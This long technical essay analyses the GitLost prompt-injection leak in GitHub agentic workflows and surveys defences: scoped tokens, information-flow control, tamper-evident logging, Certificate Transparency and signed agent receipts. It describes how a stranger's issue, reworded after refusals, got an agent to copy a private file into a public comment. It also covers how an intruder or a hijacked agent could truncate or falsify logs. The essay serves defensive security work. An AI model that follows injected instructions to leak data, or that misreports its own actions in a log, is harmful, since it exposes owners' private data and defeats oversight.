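The comment then passed the write checks for much the same reason. The maintainer had permitted comments, and there was only one. The file contained no stored secret for the filter to mask, and the configuration allowed any content in a permitted write.

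MCP Directory reports that the new wording fooled the second agent, which checks for threats, but Levi's account does not support this. He says the wording made the model "reframe its output rather than refuse it", which describes the model that read the issue. If the threat check ran as GitHub specifies, it must have approved the comment, but the published evidence does not show why. The second agent examines the proposed output and the original context but cannot access the live repositories, so it may have had no way to tell that a harmless-looking README file came from a private repository.

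An automatic check of the gateway's log could have blocked the comment before it was published. GitHub's gateway records tool calls, and the comment was posted only after the agent had finished, so the log should by then have included the agent's read of private data. Someone reviewing the log later could only have deleted the comment after it was already public.

An attacker also needs the issue to be assigned, and a stranger normally has no right to assign it. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory says the researchers did. If an organization assigns new issues automatically, the attacker only has to wait. Otherwise a staff member has to assign the issue, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. Levi says his attack also worked with other triggers.

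### The lethal trifecta

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. In GitLost, the token gave access to the data, the issue contained the instructions, and the public comment carried the data out.

The leak required all of these conditions. Without access to testlocal, the agent would have had nothing to disclose. If it had read only text written by employees, a stranger could not have made the request, and if it had replied on a private page, he could not have read the answer. GitHub's containers and firewall blocked many other ways to send data out, but the agent had to post public replies to do its job.

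Isbarov and colleagues describe agents in build pipelines in the same terms and call the trifecta "the precondition for prompt injection attacks". That is too broad, because in their own experiments an injected file caused a reviewer to overlook a flaw, which required no private data. The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that lacks one of its three elements can still do other damage.

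Willison was writing about a similar leak from May 2025. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs attacked an agent that used GitHub's MCP server on behalf of a user with private repositories. They placed an issue in a public repository. After reading it, the agent copied information from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. According to Arora's *Exfil through an approved tool*, the leaked information included a plan to move to South America and salary information.

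The agent in that demonstration was a desktop application. GitHub's 2026 design adds a separate container, a firewall and a delay before writes, and it lets a maintainer forbid pull requests. These improvements made no difference in GitLost because the maintainer had permitted both the private read and the public comment.

Invariant said that the MCP server's code was not at fault and that the problem had to be solved in the system around the agent. According to Arora, some practitioners replied that the attack was ordinary prompt injection plus a token with too much access. In an advisory on the case, BeyondMachines recommended limiting the agent to specific repositories.

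### A bad configuration or an unfixable flaw?

The same disagreement arose over GitLost. Several developers argued that Noma had made the leak possible by giving the agent a broad token. One, quoted by MCP Directory, compared it to letting pull requests from the public trigger an ordinary build job that has access to secrets. Another pointed out that GitHub already advised maintainers in its documentation to give workflows access to as few repositories as possible.

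GitHub's own description of its design supports them. GitHub states that the checks on writes do not protect against "mis-allocation of permissions at credential-minting or configuration time". A token that covers too many repositories is this kind of mistake, so GitHub had not claimed to prevent the leak.

Noma emphasizes the model's role more. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi argues, as David C does, that natural language has no clear boundary between data and instructions. He therefore recommends isolation, staged review and narrow credentials over trying to filter out the injection.

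The leak needed both the broad token and a model that followed the stranger's request. The owner can fix the token completely. No one can yet guarantee that a model will refuse, and Levi's repeated attempts show that one refusal offers little protection against an attacker who can rephrase. It is therefore more useful for an owner deciding what to do today to treat the leak as a misconfiguration. The claim that "no patch can remove it" is true of the model's susceptibility but not of the leak.

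GitHub still deserves part of the blame, because this mistake is hard to see. Someone reviewing the workflow file would have found read permissions for one repository and permission to comment. The wider access came from a stored token whose scope does not appear in the file. GitHub's compiler is supposed to reject workflows that are too permissive, but it can't check permissions that aren't in the file. GitHub issued the token and knows which repositories are public, so it could warn a maintainer, or refuse to start the run, when a public issue triggers an agent that can read private repositories.

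Nobody has measured how many organizations are exposed. MCP Directory rightly says that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is meant to test, and that a single token for a whole organization is convenient enough for others to have chosen it too. It guesses that the number of exposed organizations is "more than zero", which is probably right but gives little idea of the scale. Noma rated the flaw as critical, but that rating depends on a set-up whose frequency is unknown.

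Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not yet added the note, and it did not answer questions from The Register. MCP Directory found no code fix, public statement or CVE number when it published its account.

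### One repository per token

An owner can prevent this leak by giving the agent a token that works for only one repository. GitHub Actions already creates such a token, GITHUB_TOKEN, for each job, and it is enough for an agent that works only on its own repository.

In June 2026, a few weeks before Noma's disclosure, GitHub announced in *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) that workflows could use the built-in token and bill an organization directly for the agent's use of AI. Maintainers no longer have to create and store a broader, long-lived token just to run the agent. A workflow that reads other private repositories still needs additional access.

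Old tokens can also give an agent more access than it needs. According to GitHub, if the maintainer has not specified a token, a workflow first tries a stored token for the GitHub MCP server, then a general stored token, and finally the built-in one. If a maintainer had stored a general token with access to all repositories for another workflow, a new agent in the same repository could use it even though the narrower built-in token would have been enough. Maintainers should delete broad tokens they no longer need and avoid creating new ones.

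The drawback is that the agent loses context. A support agent might give better answers if it could read the private repository where the company keeps its design notes. The owner could instead run two agents, one that answers the public from public files and another that reads the private notes and replies only to staff. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), advises companies to treat anything an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

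One commenter on Hacker News wanted a stricter rule, that such an agent should have no permission its user lacks. Willison and Bista's rule about privileges has the same effect. This restriction is too strict for the sorting agent, but it suits an agent that only answers questions, because a stranger can already read the public repository and comment on its issues.

### Rules about authors and visibility

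In March, GitHub promised controls "in the coming months" based on who wrote a piece of content and whether a repository is public or private. Its documentation described a control based on authorship, called integrity filtering, before Noma's disclosure. When the agent requests content from GitHub, the gateway removes anything below a chosen level of trust before the model receives it. The four levels, from strictest to loosest, are "merged", "approved", "unapproved" and "none". For public repositories, the gateway automatically applies "approved", which admits only content from owners, members and collaborators.

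This default raises a doubt about Noma's claim that anyone could carry out the attack, because the filter should have removed a stranger's issue if the agent fetched it through the gateway. MCP Directory says the filter was active, but the configuration it quotes takes the trust level from a variable whose value it does not show. The issue may also have come from an account the filter trusted, or its text may have entered the prompt without passing through the gateway. Noma showed that an agent with a broad token can leak a private file, but it is less clear whether an outsider could have caused this under the default filter.

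The filter is also awkward for the sorting agent, whose job is to read strangers' issues. The agent's owner would have to lower the trust level or use GitHub's option to have someone approve each issue with a label. But a person who approves dozens of issues a day might well approve a polite note about a customer meeting.

A rule based on repository visibility would address GitLost more directly. The gateway could block reads of private repositories in any run started by a public issue, or block the run from publishing anything after a private read. GitHub's documentation describes neither rule. The configuration from Noma's demonstration includes a setting for which repositories the agent may read, so a maintainer may be able to restrict a broad token at the gateway. This setting did not exclude testlocal in Noma's run, since the agent was able to read it.

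Maintainers can also add their own steps to the threat check, such as a scanner for secrets. One such step could search the record of tool calls for reads from other repositories and block the comment if it found any. The job would need access to that record, but the step would not rely on a model's judgement.

### Following the data: information-flow control

Blocking public writes after a private read is a simple form of information-flow control. Systems of this kind generally label each piece of data with who may read it and carry the labels along when a program combines or copies the data. Wherever data can leave the system, they check its label against the audience.

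Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. If an answer draws on the issue and on the private file, then

R(answer) = R(issue) ∩ R(file).

Everyone may read the issue, but only members of the organization may read the file, so only members may read the answer. Everyone can read a comment on a public issue, and that audience is larger than R(answer), so the gateway blocks the comment. If the agent had used only the public file, R(answer) would have been everyone and the gateway could have posted the comment.

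It is hard to tell what information an answer draws on. A model generates its output from everything in its context, so a cautious gateway has to assume that the answer depends on all of it. Once the agent had read anything private, such a gateway would block it from posting even "Thank you for your report" for the rest of the run.

CaMeL, the design presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by tracking each value separately. A planning model receives only the owner's instructions and writes a short program to carry them out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, keeps each value's labels and checks a policy before each tool call.

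For a workflow like Noma's, the planning model might write this:

```
issue = read_issue("poc")
reply = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", issue)
add_comment("poc", reply)
```

The quarantined model would still read the stranger's request for the private file, but it could not fetch the file, and the planning model would have finished writing the program without seeing the request. At worst, the stranger could get a silly or misleading comment.

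Suppose that the owner did want the agent to look up files for people. The program would then have to let the issue determine which file to read:

```
issue = read_issue("poc")
wanted = quarantined_model("Which file does this ask for?", issue)
text = read_file(wanted)
add_comment("poc", text)
```

Now the stranger can choose which file in testlocal the program reads. The labels still prevent the leak, because the interpreter marks the text as readable by members only and the policy for public comments rejects it at the program's last line. If someone asks about a file in poc, the same program succeeds.

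Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and includes injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. At the median, it also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so each task would cost the owner much more. For an agent that answers a few dozen issues a day, that extra cost is probably small compared with the damage from a leaked repository.

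The guarantee depends on people writing the labels and policies correctly. If a maintainer marks a private repository as public by mistake, CaMeL will publish its contents. Information can also leak indirectly. If the agent posts a comment only when a private file contains a certain word, a stranger can tell whether the word is there by checking for the comment.

CaMeL is also poorly suited to open-ended work. A request such as "fix whatever this issue describes" requires a plan that depends on the issue, but the planning model has to write its program before the issue is read. When a policy blocks a call, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it, but an unattended GitHub workflow has no user to ask. Its owner would have to let the call fail or leave it for a person to review later.

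## How a log reveals tampering: Certificate Transparency

GitHub keeps the logs of its agentic workflows out of the agent's reach, but an intruder who took over the logging component, or an owner who wanted to hide a leak, could still alter them. Some log designs let a reader detect such changes. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies one of these designs across the web.

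### Eight records in a chain

Suppose a gateway logs eight calls by the sorting agent, including a leak like GitLost:

| Record | Call |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read issue 42 |
| 2 | Label issue 42 "bug" |
| 3 | Read a file in a private repository |
| 4 | Post a comment on issue 42 |
| 5 | Read issue 43 |
| 6 | Label issue 43 "enhancement" |
| 7 | Read issue 44 |
| 8 | Label issue 44 "bug" |

In a hash chain, the gateway stores a hash with each record and computes it from the record and the previous hash. If xᵢ is the text of record i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, then

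hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ),

where h₀ is empty. So h₃ depends on records 1 to 3, and h₈ depends on all eight. To check the log, a reader repeats the calculation for each record and compares the result with the stored hash.

Now someone changes record 3 to "Read the public README". Which check fails depends on how much else he changes:

| What the forger does | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| Changes record 3 only | The check on h₃ |
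| Also replaces h₃ | The check on h₄, which the gateway computed from the old h₃ |
| Replaces h₃ to h₇ | The check on h₈ |
| Replaces h₃ to h₈ | None |
| Deletes records 3 to 8 | None |

The chain therefore exposes accidents and careless forgers, but anyone with write access can recompute six hashes almost instantly, without a secret. Cutting records off the end, called truncation, is even easier because the remaining records still form a valid chain. An intruder has good reason to truncate, since the newest records are the most likely to show how he got in. Only a reader who had kept the original h₈ elsewhere would notice either change.

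### Signatures, and keys that change

The gateway can sign each hash with a private key. A forger who can edit the log file but lacks the key then cannot sign replacements for h₃ to h₈. But the gateway needs the key for every new record, so an intruder who controls the gateway can sign too. Signatures also do not reveal truncation, because the signature on h₆ is still valid after someone deletes records 7 and 8.

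Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, limit what a stolen key is worth by changing it after every record. Applied to the gateway, their method works as follows:

1. Before the first record, the gateway and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, K₁.
2. For record i, the gateway computes hᵢ and stores it with a keyed fingerprint, HMAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ).
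3. It computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and permanently erases Kᵢ.

An intruder who breaks in after record 5 finds K₆, which lets him forge record 6 and everything after it. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so he cannot work out K₃, which he would need to make a valid fingerprint for a false record 3. The trusted machine still has K₁ and can derive every later key to check the log. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record under a key derived from the same secret, so the intruder cannot read the older records either. That would suit a gateway whose logs contain private code.

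No scheme of this kind protects the records written after the break-in. Kelsey himself warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in an email that Travis H. replied to in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). An agent that writes its own log can leave out a call or misdescribe it, and the keys will still authenticate the false account. This is a strong reason to have the gateway write the log.

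Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found a further weakness in how readers check the log before the trusted machine has received all of it. Schneier and Kelsey let a reader recompute the chain and send only the latest hash and fingerprint to the trusted machine, assuming that a valid fingerprint on h₈ means all earlier records are valid too. But the intruder who broke in after record 5 can alter record 3 and recompute h₃ to h₅. The fingerprints on records 3 to 5 no longer match, but he can write records 6 to 8 with valid fingerprints, so the reader's check on h₈ succeeds. The trusted machine will catch him only if it checks every fingerprint separately.

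Ma and Tsudik also argue that the scheme does not detect truncation, which is only partly right. If the intruder deletes records 3 to 5, the remaining two will look like a valid short log to anyone who checks at that moment. But the intruder has K₆, and he would need K₃ to write a new third record. The log can therefore never grow again, and he cannot add the closing record that Schneier and Kelsey require. If the agents keep working but the log stops growing, their owner should become suspicious, although the intruder may be able to pass it off as a crash.

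The proposed remedy is to combine all the fingerprints into one and erase the individual ones. The intruder cannot take the last three records back out of the combined value, so the check fails if the log is truncated. But a reader who wants to check a single record then has to process the entire log, unless the gateway keeps the individual fingerprints and combines them in a more elaborate way.

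### Anchoring every hour

Changing keys protect an honest owner from an intruder, but they do not protect anyone from the owner, who may also control the trusted machine and so know K₁. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's keeper was never trustworthy. The log then needs anchoring, which means storing its latest hash where the keeper cannot alter it. They suggest a newspaper, though a customer's or competitor's server would also work.

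Suppose the gateway anchors its latest hash every hour on the hour. The agent leaks the private file at 10:12, and an intruder takes over the gateway at 10:40. If the log is only a signed chain, he can rewrite everything since 10:00, and the gateway will anchor a hash of the false version at 11:00. If he had taken over at 10:59, he could have rewritten 59 minutes of records. At 11:05 he would have been too late to hide the leak, because the hash anchored at 11:00 already depended on the record of it. He could still delete records, but the remaining ones would no longer produce the anchored hash.

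With both remedies in place, the intruder who arrives at 10:40 cannot forge earlier records because the keys change, and the 10:00 anchor limits how many records he can cut off unnoticed. A dishonest owner with K₁ can still rewrite up to an hour of records before each anchor.

The GitLost leak took six calls in one workflow run, so an attack and its clean-up could easily fit between two hourly anchors. Schneier and Kelsey advise owners to set the interval by how often they expect a break-in, and to send records to the trusted machine once or twice a minute if they expect break-ins that often. Anchors are small enough to send every minute. SHA-256, the most common hash function for this purpose, produces a 32-byte hash, so a day's anchors come to about 46 kilobytes.

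Somebody also has to compare the anchors with the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a keeper who knows nobody will ever check a particular anchor can change the records it covers without risk. A failed check shows that the log has changed since the anchor was made, but the anchor cannot restore the missing text.

### The same records in a tree

With a chain, a reader who wants to confirm that record 3 belongs to an anchored log needs every later record, or at least its hash. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The gateway hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

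```
                      R8
             /                  \
          N1234                N5678
         /     \              /     \
       N12     N34          N56     N78
      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     L1  L2  L3  L4       L5  L6  L7  L8
```

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) defines each leaf as Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ xᵢ) and every value above the leaves as H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading 0 or 1 prevents a forger from passing off two joined hashes as a record.

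An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has the anchored root R8 and a copy of record 3. The gateway sends three hashes, L4, N12 and N5678, and the auditor calculates:

```
L3    = H(0 ‖ record 3)
N34   = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N1234 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
R8    = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678)
```

If the last line matches the anchored root, the record is genuine, because an altered record 3 would give a different L3 and therefore a different root. The auditor does not need to see the other seven records.

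A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains the whole of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the gateway anchored a root, R6, when the log had six records, and another when it had eight. It now sends N1234, N56 and N78, from which the auditor can rebuild both roots:

```
R6 = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N56)
R8 = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ H(1 ‖ N56 ‖ N78))
```

If someone changed record 3 between the two anchors, N1234 would change too. The old value would reproduce only R6 and the new value only the new root, so the gateway could not send a single value that satisfied both lines. Truncating the log would also fail, because the gateway cannot produce this proof from five records once six have been anchored.

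Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A million records need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. In Crosby and Wallach's test log of 80 million events, a proof that a randomly chosen event was present took 3,100 bytes, where a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes. Their tree handles gaps slightly differently from Laurie and colleagues'. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

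An owner with one sorting agent does not need this efficiency. Crosby and Wallach accept that a chain is adequate when there are few events or every auditor receives all of them anyway. A tree is better for a gateway that serves many customers who each want to check only their own records.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree to prove that a search result is complete. The gateway could flag every read of a private repository and every value above it in the tree. In the example, flagging record 3 would also flag N34, N1234 and the root, but not N5678. If the hashes cover the flags, a reader can confirm from N5678 alone that records 5 to 8 contain no private read. The same technique lets a keeper delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would help a company that is not allowed to keep personal data forever. The technique depends on the gateway setting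 the flags correctly when it writes each record.

### Why the web logs its certificates

Any authority that browsers trust can sign a certificate for any site, so one that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has broken into, can vouch for an impostor. The real owner of the site might never find out. Certificate Transparency makes authorities publish what they sign, in logs that anyone can read. Laurie and colleagues, who were then at Google, specified it like this:

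1. The authority sends a certificate to one or more logs. It can do so before issuing the final version, by sending a near-copy that browsers will reject.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, conventionally 24 hours.
3. The website sends the timestamp to the browser along with the certificate. The browser refuses a certificate that has none.
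4. Other programs, called monitors, read the logs.

Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy requires a certificate with embedded timestamps to have them from several logs, run by at least two different operators. A single dishonest operator therefore cannot make Chrome accept an unpublished certificate.

A monitor checks the log's operator by downloading the entries, rebuilding the tree and comparing its root with the one the operator signed. Each time the operator signs a new root, the monitor fetches the new entries and either rebuilds the tree or asks for a consistency proof. The monitor also looks for certificates that should not have been issued. A bank, for example, can watch for certificates for its domain that it did not order, then ask the authority to revoke them.

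The logs do not determine whether a certificate is fraudulent. Laurie and colleagues note that a certificate with a valid timestamp may still be fraudulent, because the site's owner might not have checked the log or the certificate authority might have refused to revoke it.

### One log, two histories

The operator of a log can cheat without breaking any of the proofs by presenting a split view. The operator keeps two trees, one with a fraudulent certificate and one without it, and uses the first to answer the victim's browser and the second to answer the monitors. Each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions, so everyone's checks succeed. The keeper of an agent log could do the same by showing one version of record 3 to a customer and another to an auditor.

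If two people compare the signed roots they have received from a log's operator and find two that cannot both belong to one growing log, they have proof of misconduct, and the operator cannot deny having signed both. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to exchange roots this way, which they called gossip, but left the method for a later document.

Newer logs use witnesses instead. A witness is an independent server that stores the last root it received from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. The specification *tlog cosignature* includes a sample of what a reader receives: the log's name, its size (20,852,163 entries), its root, and signatures from the operator and a witness. Before trusting an inclusion proof, the reader checks that enough witnesses have signed the root.

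How many are enough follows from simple arithmetic. If there are M witnesses and a reader requires signatures from N of them, any two sets of N must have at least

2N − M

witnesses in common. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting histories, so all the shared ones would have to be dishonest for a split view to succeed. With three witnesses and two signatures required, one dishonest witness is enough. With five witnesses and four signatures, the operator would need three. The formula assumes that all readers rely on the same pool. If the customer and the auditor trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show a different history to each group.

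Witnesses never look at the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Likewise, a witness to the sorting agent's log would sign the root whether or not the gateway had recorded the leak. Finding bad entries is a separate task, and according to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people often forget one of the checks because they assume the others have already verified the log.

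### How the system runs in 2026

Certificate Transparency has outgrown its original software. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates and runs logs, announced in August 2025 that it would close its logs of the 2013 type by 28 February 2026. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its old logs each used a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and the cloud bill was approaching seven figures a year. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it, and limits on downloads slowed monitors. Some important logs also failed to add certificates within the promised time, and browsers can stop trusting a log for this.

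The replacement is called Static CT, which Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023. The operator publishes the tree as ordinary files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which any web server can store and copy cheaply. The log also adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the timestamp, so the timestamp is no longer a promise to add the certificate later. The tree and its guarantees are unchanged. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports Valsorda's estimate that Tuscolo, the first log of this kind, costs about $10,000 a year to run. Let's Encrypt's bill covered several logs, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but $10,000 is low enough for small organizations to take part, and at least one has.

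Static CT, the new type of log, keeps the 2013 specification's method for submitting certificates but changes how people read the log. By June 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* listed only logs of this type. Chrome's rules had still required one timestamp from a log of the old type, but in November 2025 DeBlasio wrote in *Discussion* that Chrome's team was increasingly comfortable dropping this requirement. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the official successor to the 2013 specification but had less influence on this change.

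Browsers still rely mainly on the signed timestamp and do not check an inclusion proof. Aas says the new timestamps, which include the certificate's position in the log, are a step toward such a check. Valsorda describes newer logs for other purposes, such as directories of users' encryption keys, where the reader's program checks inclusion proofs and is better protected against split views. These logs are a better model for an agent log than the web's system.

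### What agent logs lack

Certificates are public, so anyone can search the logs for bad certificates. Agent records contain private code, customer names and prompts. The gateway's owner can still publish the roots, and witnesses can sign them, because a root reveals almost nothing about the records beneath it. But only people with access to the records can look for a bad call.

An inclusion proof for one record can reveal the contents of another. The proof for record 3 contains L4, the hash of record 4. Agent records are often short and predictable, so a reader could hash likely guesses, such as "Post a comment on issue 42", until one matched L4. The gateway can prevent this by adding a different random value to each record before hashing it.

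The people who read certificate logs also have a clear motive to check them and an easy way to spot a bad entry. The bank cares about certificates in its own name and knows which ones it ordered. A customer whose file an agent leaked has a motive but normally can't see the log, and the leak may look like an ordinary read followed by an ordinary comment. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes a related system that comes closer to what agents need. It logs the encryption keys of people who use a messaging service, and each user can check the keys attached to their own account. A gateway could similarly let each customer check the records that concern them, if it could tell which records those were.

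The hardest part of Certificate Transparency to reproduce is the browser's refusal. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so authorities have little choice but to log them. GitHub, however, accepts any call with a valid token, whether or not anybody logged it. An owner can impose a similar rule internally, as Hartman does when he forbids the broker to issue credentials while the log is down, but the owner can also switch that rule off. An outsider would be convinced only if the service receiving the call required proof that a log had recorded it. The documentation for the GitHub and Slack calls described earlier lists no such requirement.

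Some designs use several signers that all belong to the operator. Coproduct's *Split-Trust*, from a small open-source project for agent logs, recommends spreading the signers across separate machines or cloud providers and requiring a quorum. An intruder on one machine then cannot rewrite the history, but the operator still can because he controls every signer.

An outsider who suspects that calls are missing from the log needs to compare it with the service's own records, as Hartman recommends. If GitHub's records show nine calls and the gateway's log contains only eight, the log is incomplete even though all its proofs are valid.

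## Signed records of agent actions: draft formats, protected hardware and the law

A hash chain can show that someone changed a log, but it does not specify what each record should contain or who should write it. Several people have proposed standard formats for recording agent actions. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes one of the smaller ones, in which each receipt is a signed record of one action that an auditor can check later. Sahu says that commercial macOS software already uses the format.

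### One receipt, field by field

In the draft's worked example, the coding agent Claude Code wants to publish a package on npm, a public index of JavaScript software. A rule requires a person to approve this, and twelve seconds later a user called Alice does. The receipt for her approval is a single line in a file, with these fields:

| Field | Contents | In Alice's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| step_id | An identifier for this action, unique within the log | 01J8Z7QXB2 |
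| action_id | The kind of action | kriya.gate.approval |
| params | Details of the action | The rule (npm-publish), who approved (alice) and the decision (approved) |
| success | Whether the action succeeded | true |
| ts_ms | The time by the signer's own clock, in milliseconds since 1970 | 1755300012000 |
| actor | The agent and the user, as named by the signer | Agent claude-code, user alice |
| prev_hash | The hash of the previous receipt | 18a2a79a... |
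| public_key | The key that a reader needs to check the signature | 8a88e3dd... |
| signature | The signer's signature | 891dc88a... |

The policy decision has no field of its own and goes into action_id and params, so two companies could record the same refusal in different ways. The success field also does not distinguish a call that a rule blocked from one that GitHub rejected, because both are recorded as "false". In this receipt, "true" seems to mean that the approval went through. It does not show that npm accepted the package, and neither of the draft's two sample receipts records that.

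### The same bytes every time

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but JSON, the receipt's text format, allows the same content to be written in many ways. If a program swaps the order of "user" and "agent" or adds a space, the original signature will no longer match.

Sahu therefore specifies how to build the bytes that the signer signs and the auditor checks. The seven fields from step_id to prev_hash go in a fixed order, without spaces, and the names inside params go in alphabetical order. If a receipt has no actor, the field is left out. The signature method, Ed25519, always produces the same signature from the same key and bytes, so developers can test their software against the draft's published examples. Programs round and print fractions differently, so Sahu advises recording a price as a whole number of cents.

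Each receipt links to the one before it through prev_hash, a hash of the previous line exactly as it stands in the file, including its signature. An auditor can therefore check the chain without re-encoding anything. According to Sahu, comparable drafts hash a re-encoded version instead.

Companies can add their own fields to a receipt, but only the hash in the next receipt covers them, not the signature. The newest receipt has no next receipt yet, so anyone who can edit the file can change its added fields without causing a check to fail.

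### Checking a log without a network

An auditor needs only the file and the signer's public key to check the log. For each line, the auditor's program rebuilds the signed bytes, checks the signature and compares prev_hash with the hash of the previous line. If someone changes "alice" to "mallory" in the first sample receipt, the program reports a bad signature on line 1 and a broken link on line 2. The check works offline, which suits sites without internet access and auditors who do not trust the log's owner to run an honest checking service.

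The program must also confirm that the public key belongs to the expected signer. Each receipt carries a public key, so a forger could generate a new key pair and sign an invented log, and every signature in it would be valid. The auditor therefore has to get the real key from a source other than the log.

### Unaltered, attributable, complete, true

People may want four things from a log, and a signature supplies only part of them:

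| Property | Does a signature supply it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered: the record is as the signer wrote it | Yes, against anyone who cannot use the key | A key that intruders cannot reach |
| Attributable: a known party vouches for the record | Yes, for the holder of the key | Separate proof of which agent and user were involved |
| Complete: the log contains every action | No | A logger that no call can avoid, an outside copy of the latest hash, and the service's own records |
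| True: the recorded events happened | No | An honest logger and, again, the service's records |

The chain reveals a receipt missing from the middle but, like other chains, cannot by itself reveal truncation or unrecorded actions.

The signature on the npm receipt ties it only to a key, which the auditor may know belongs to a certain company. It doesn't verify Alice's name, which the signer wrote in. Sahu calls the actor field attribution rather than authentication, unless an outside identity system backs it up.

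Sahu warns companies not to claim that such a log shows everything an agent did, and suggests the safer claim that nobody has altered the log since the signer wrote it. That claim is still a little too strong because, by Sahu's own account, someone with the key can edit old receipts and sign them again.

### A crash before the receipt

If the gateway posts a comment for the sorting agent and crashes before writing the receipt, the comment is public but the log has no record of it. After a restart, the gateway links its next receipt to the last one saved, and every check succeeds. An attacker who could crash the gateway at the right moment could hide calls this way.

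A format with one receipt per action invites this problem. The success field is mandatory, and the gateway cannot fill it in until GitHub has replied. Databases avoid a similar problem by writing down a change before they make it. A gateway could do the same:

1. It signs a record of what it is about to do and waits until the record is safely on disk.
2. It sends the call to GitHub.
3. It signs a second record with the outcome, which refers back to the first.

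| When the gateway crashes | What the log contains | What happened at GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the intent | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the intent, before the call | Intent only | Nothing |
| After the call, before the outcome | Intent only | GitHub may have posted the comment |
| After the outcome | Both records | The comment was posted or refused, as recorded |

An intent with no recorded outcome therefore means the outcome is unknown. An investigator knows from the intent to look at GitHub, and has to check there whether the comment was posted. The gateway has to make the same check before it tries again, or it may post the comment twice.

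*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) comes close to this remedy. It has separate records for a tool call and the tool's response, and it requires an agent that restarts after a crash to add a record of the gap. But every record needs an outcome, and none of the permitted outcomes means "pending". In Sharif's sample log, the record of a tool call includes success and a duration of 145 milliseconds, which could be recorded only after the call had finished. A developer who copied the sample would lose both records in a crash during the call.

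### Many drafts, no standard

Sharif's records also differ from Sahu's. They distinguish five outcomes, including "denied" and "timeout", which is more useful than a yes or no. Each session ends with a closing record that gives the number of other records, so if someone cuts off the end of a finished session, the closing record will be missing. But a crash also leaves a session without a closing record, and monitoring software is then supposed to add a substitute, so an intruder could delete records and make the loss look like a crash.

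Signatures are optional in Sharif's format, and the agent makes them with its own key. A hijacked agent that can use this key can sign a false account of its actions. Sahu's approach is better because it gives the key to the program that enforces the rules, but Sahu expects that program to run beside the agent. Guan took Copilot's credentials from the memory of a neighbouring process, and a signing key held there would be just as exposed.

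Other drafts build on SCITT, an IETF design for transparency services, which register signed statements and return proof of registration. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it is different from Sahu's receipt. Sahu reports that two of these drafts, by Toraman and Mih, register records of agent actions but still allow offline checks, and that a third, by Emirdag, numbers the records and gives the log to an independent custodian. An outside party like this makes it harder to cut off the end of a log unnoticed, but Sahu makes using one optional because some sites cannot reach one.

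None of these agent formats is an adopted standard. The IETF has published SCITT's general architecture, but the agent versions are still drafts. Sahu's individual draft seeks only "informational" status and expires on 17 February 2027. Sharif's draft, which was due to expire on 29 September 2026, aimed for the standards track. Sahu compares the new format with seven others and takes the overlap as evidence of a real need. That is fair, but until a standard is adopted, an auditor with several clients may have to support several incompatible formats.

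### Omega: a logger its owner cannot rewrite

A company that runs its own logger can sign any record it wants. Keeping copies of the hashes outside the company would stop it from changing records later, but not from creating false ones in the first place. Sahu concedes that nothing in the receipt format detects such false records.

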